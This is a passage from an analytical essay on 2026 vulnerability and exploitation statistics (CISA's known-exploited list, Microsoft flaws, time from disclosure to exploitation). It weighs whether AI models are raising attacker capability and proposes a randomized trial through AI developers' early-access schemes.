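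Newer figures show a rise. The US cybersecurity agency CISA keeps a list of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited. Additions in the first quarter of 2026 were roughly in line with 2025, according to Cisco Talos' *The Q1 Vulnerability Pulse* (2026). By the middle of the year they were up 13%, according to Cisco Talos' *Don't swing at everything* (2026), and by the end of September they were up 37%, as Rosendahl (2026), in *The Q3 Vulnerability Pulse*, reports. KBY Technologies' *CISA KEV 2026* (2026) has the latest count, and KBY Technologies' *Patch Tuesday 2026* (2026) has the figures for Microsoft:

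| What the source counts | 2026 | Change from 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All published flaws, to September | Over 70,000 | Up 105% |
| Additions to CISA's list, to 27 November | 324 | Up 45% |
| Microsoft's published flaws, to November | 5,552 | 4.7 times as many |
| Microsoft flaws marked as exploited, to November | 21 | Down from 23 |

Additions to CISA's list have sped up. They were 13% above the previous year's level after six months and 37% above it after nine. If additions in 2025 were spread evenly over the year, the third quarter alone was about 85% above the year before. Businesses are also reporting more incidents, according to data from the insurance broker Marsh covered in Claims Journal's *AI Advances Coincide With Sharp Rise in Cyber Incidents, Marsh Data Shows* (2026). The September observation is therefore partly out of date, although the number of exploited flaws is still growing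 much more slowly than the number of published ones. Attackers had exploited three of the 975 Microsoft flaws in the September release, according to Dontje's *There's only so much code* (2026).

None of the flaw counts measures attacks directly. Hinton (2026) explains in *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says* that CISA's list counts distinct flaws, and attackers can use one flaw against many organisations. CISA also waits for evidence before adding a flaw, so its figures for recent months may be too low. The number of published flaws has grown partly because more organisations can now register them, so Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard, never divides one count by the other.

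Catalogues also give very different totals. Zero Day Clock, which combines several of them, shows 674 flaws newly listed as exploited in the first eight months of 2026. Greig (2026), in *Google*, reports that the company's researchers counted 141 flaws that were both published and exploited in the same months, already more than the 127 in all of 2025.

How attackers learn about flaws may be a better indicator than how many they exploit. If strong models could find whatever flaws attackers needed, attackers should be using more zero-days. Google's researchers instead attribute most of the increase in exploitation to attackers quickly exploiting flaws that already have patches. In one case, an AI agent from the security company Hacktron found a flaw in BeyondTrust software. Within four days of the flaw's publication, one group was exploiting it, and within a week five more were. In the third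 quarter, 71% of exploitation began within a week of disclosure (Pogorelec, 2026, *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*).

Rosendahl's figures are consistent with this. CISA added 29% of the flaws from 2026 on its list on the day they were published, only about two percentage points more than in 2025. Attackers still seem to depend heavily on what defenders publish, which slightly favours the context thesis. But they may rely on published flaws because it is easier, or because they don't yet have the best models. A jump in the share of zero-days once open models match Mythos would support the capability thesis.

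AI developers could provide much better evidence through their early-access schemes. When a scheme has more qualified applicants than places, the developer could choose by lottery, then help a random half of the winners and a random half of the losers connect their code and logs to an AI. This would be a field version of the missing experiment, at least for defenders. A scheme with a few hundred members would have too few breaches to compare the groups, but authorised penetration tests by an AI attacker would give every firm a result within days.
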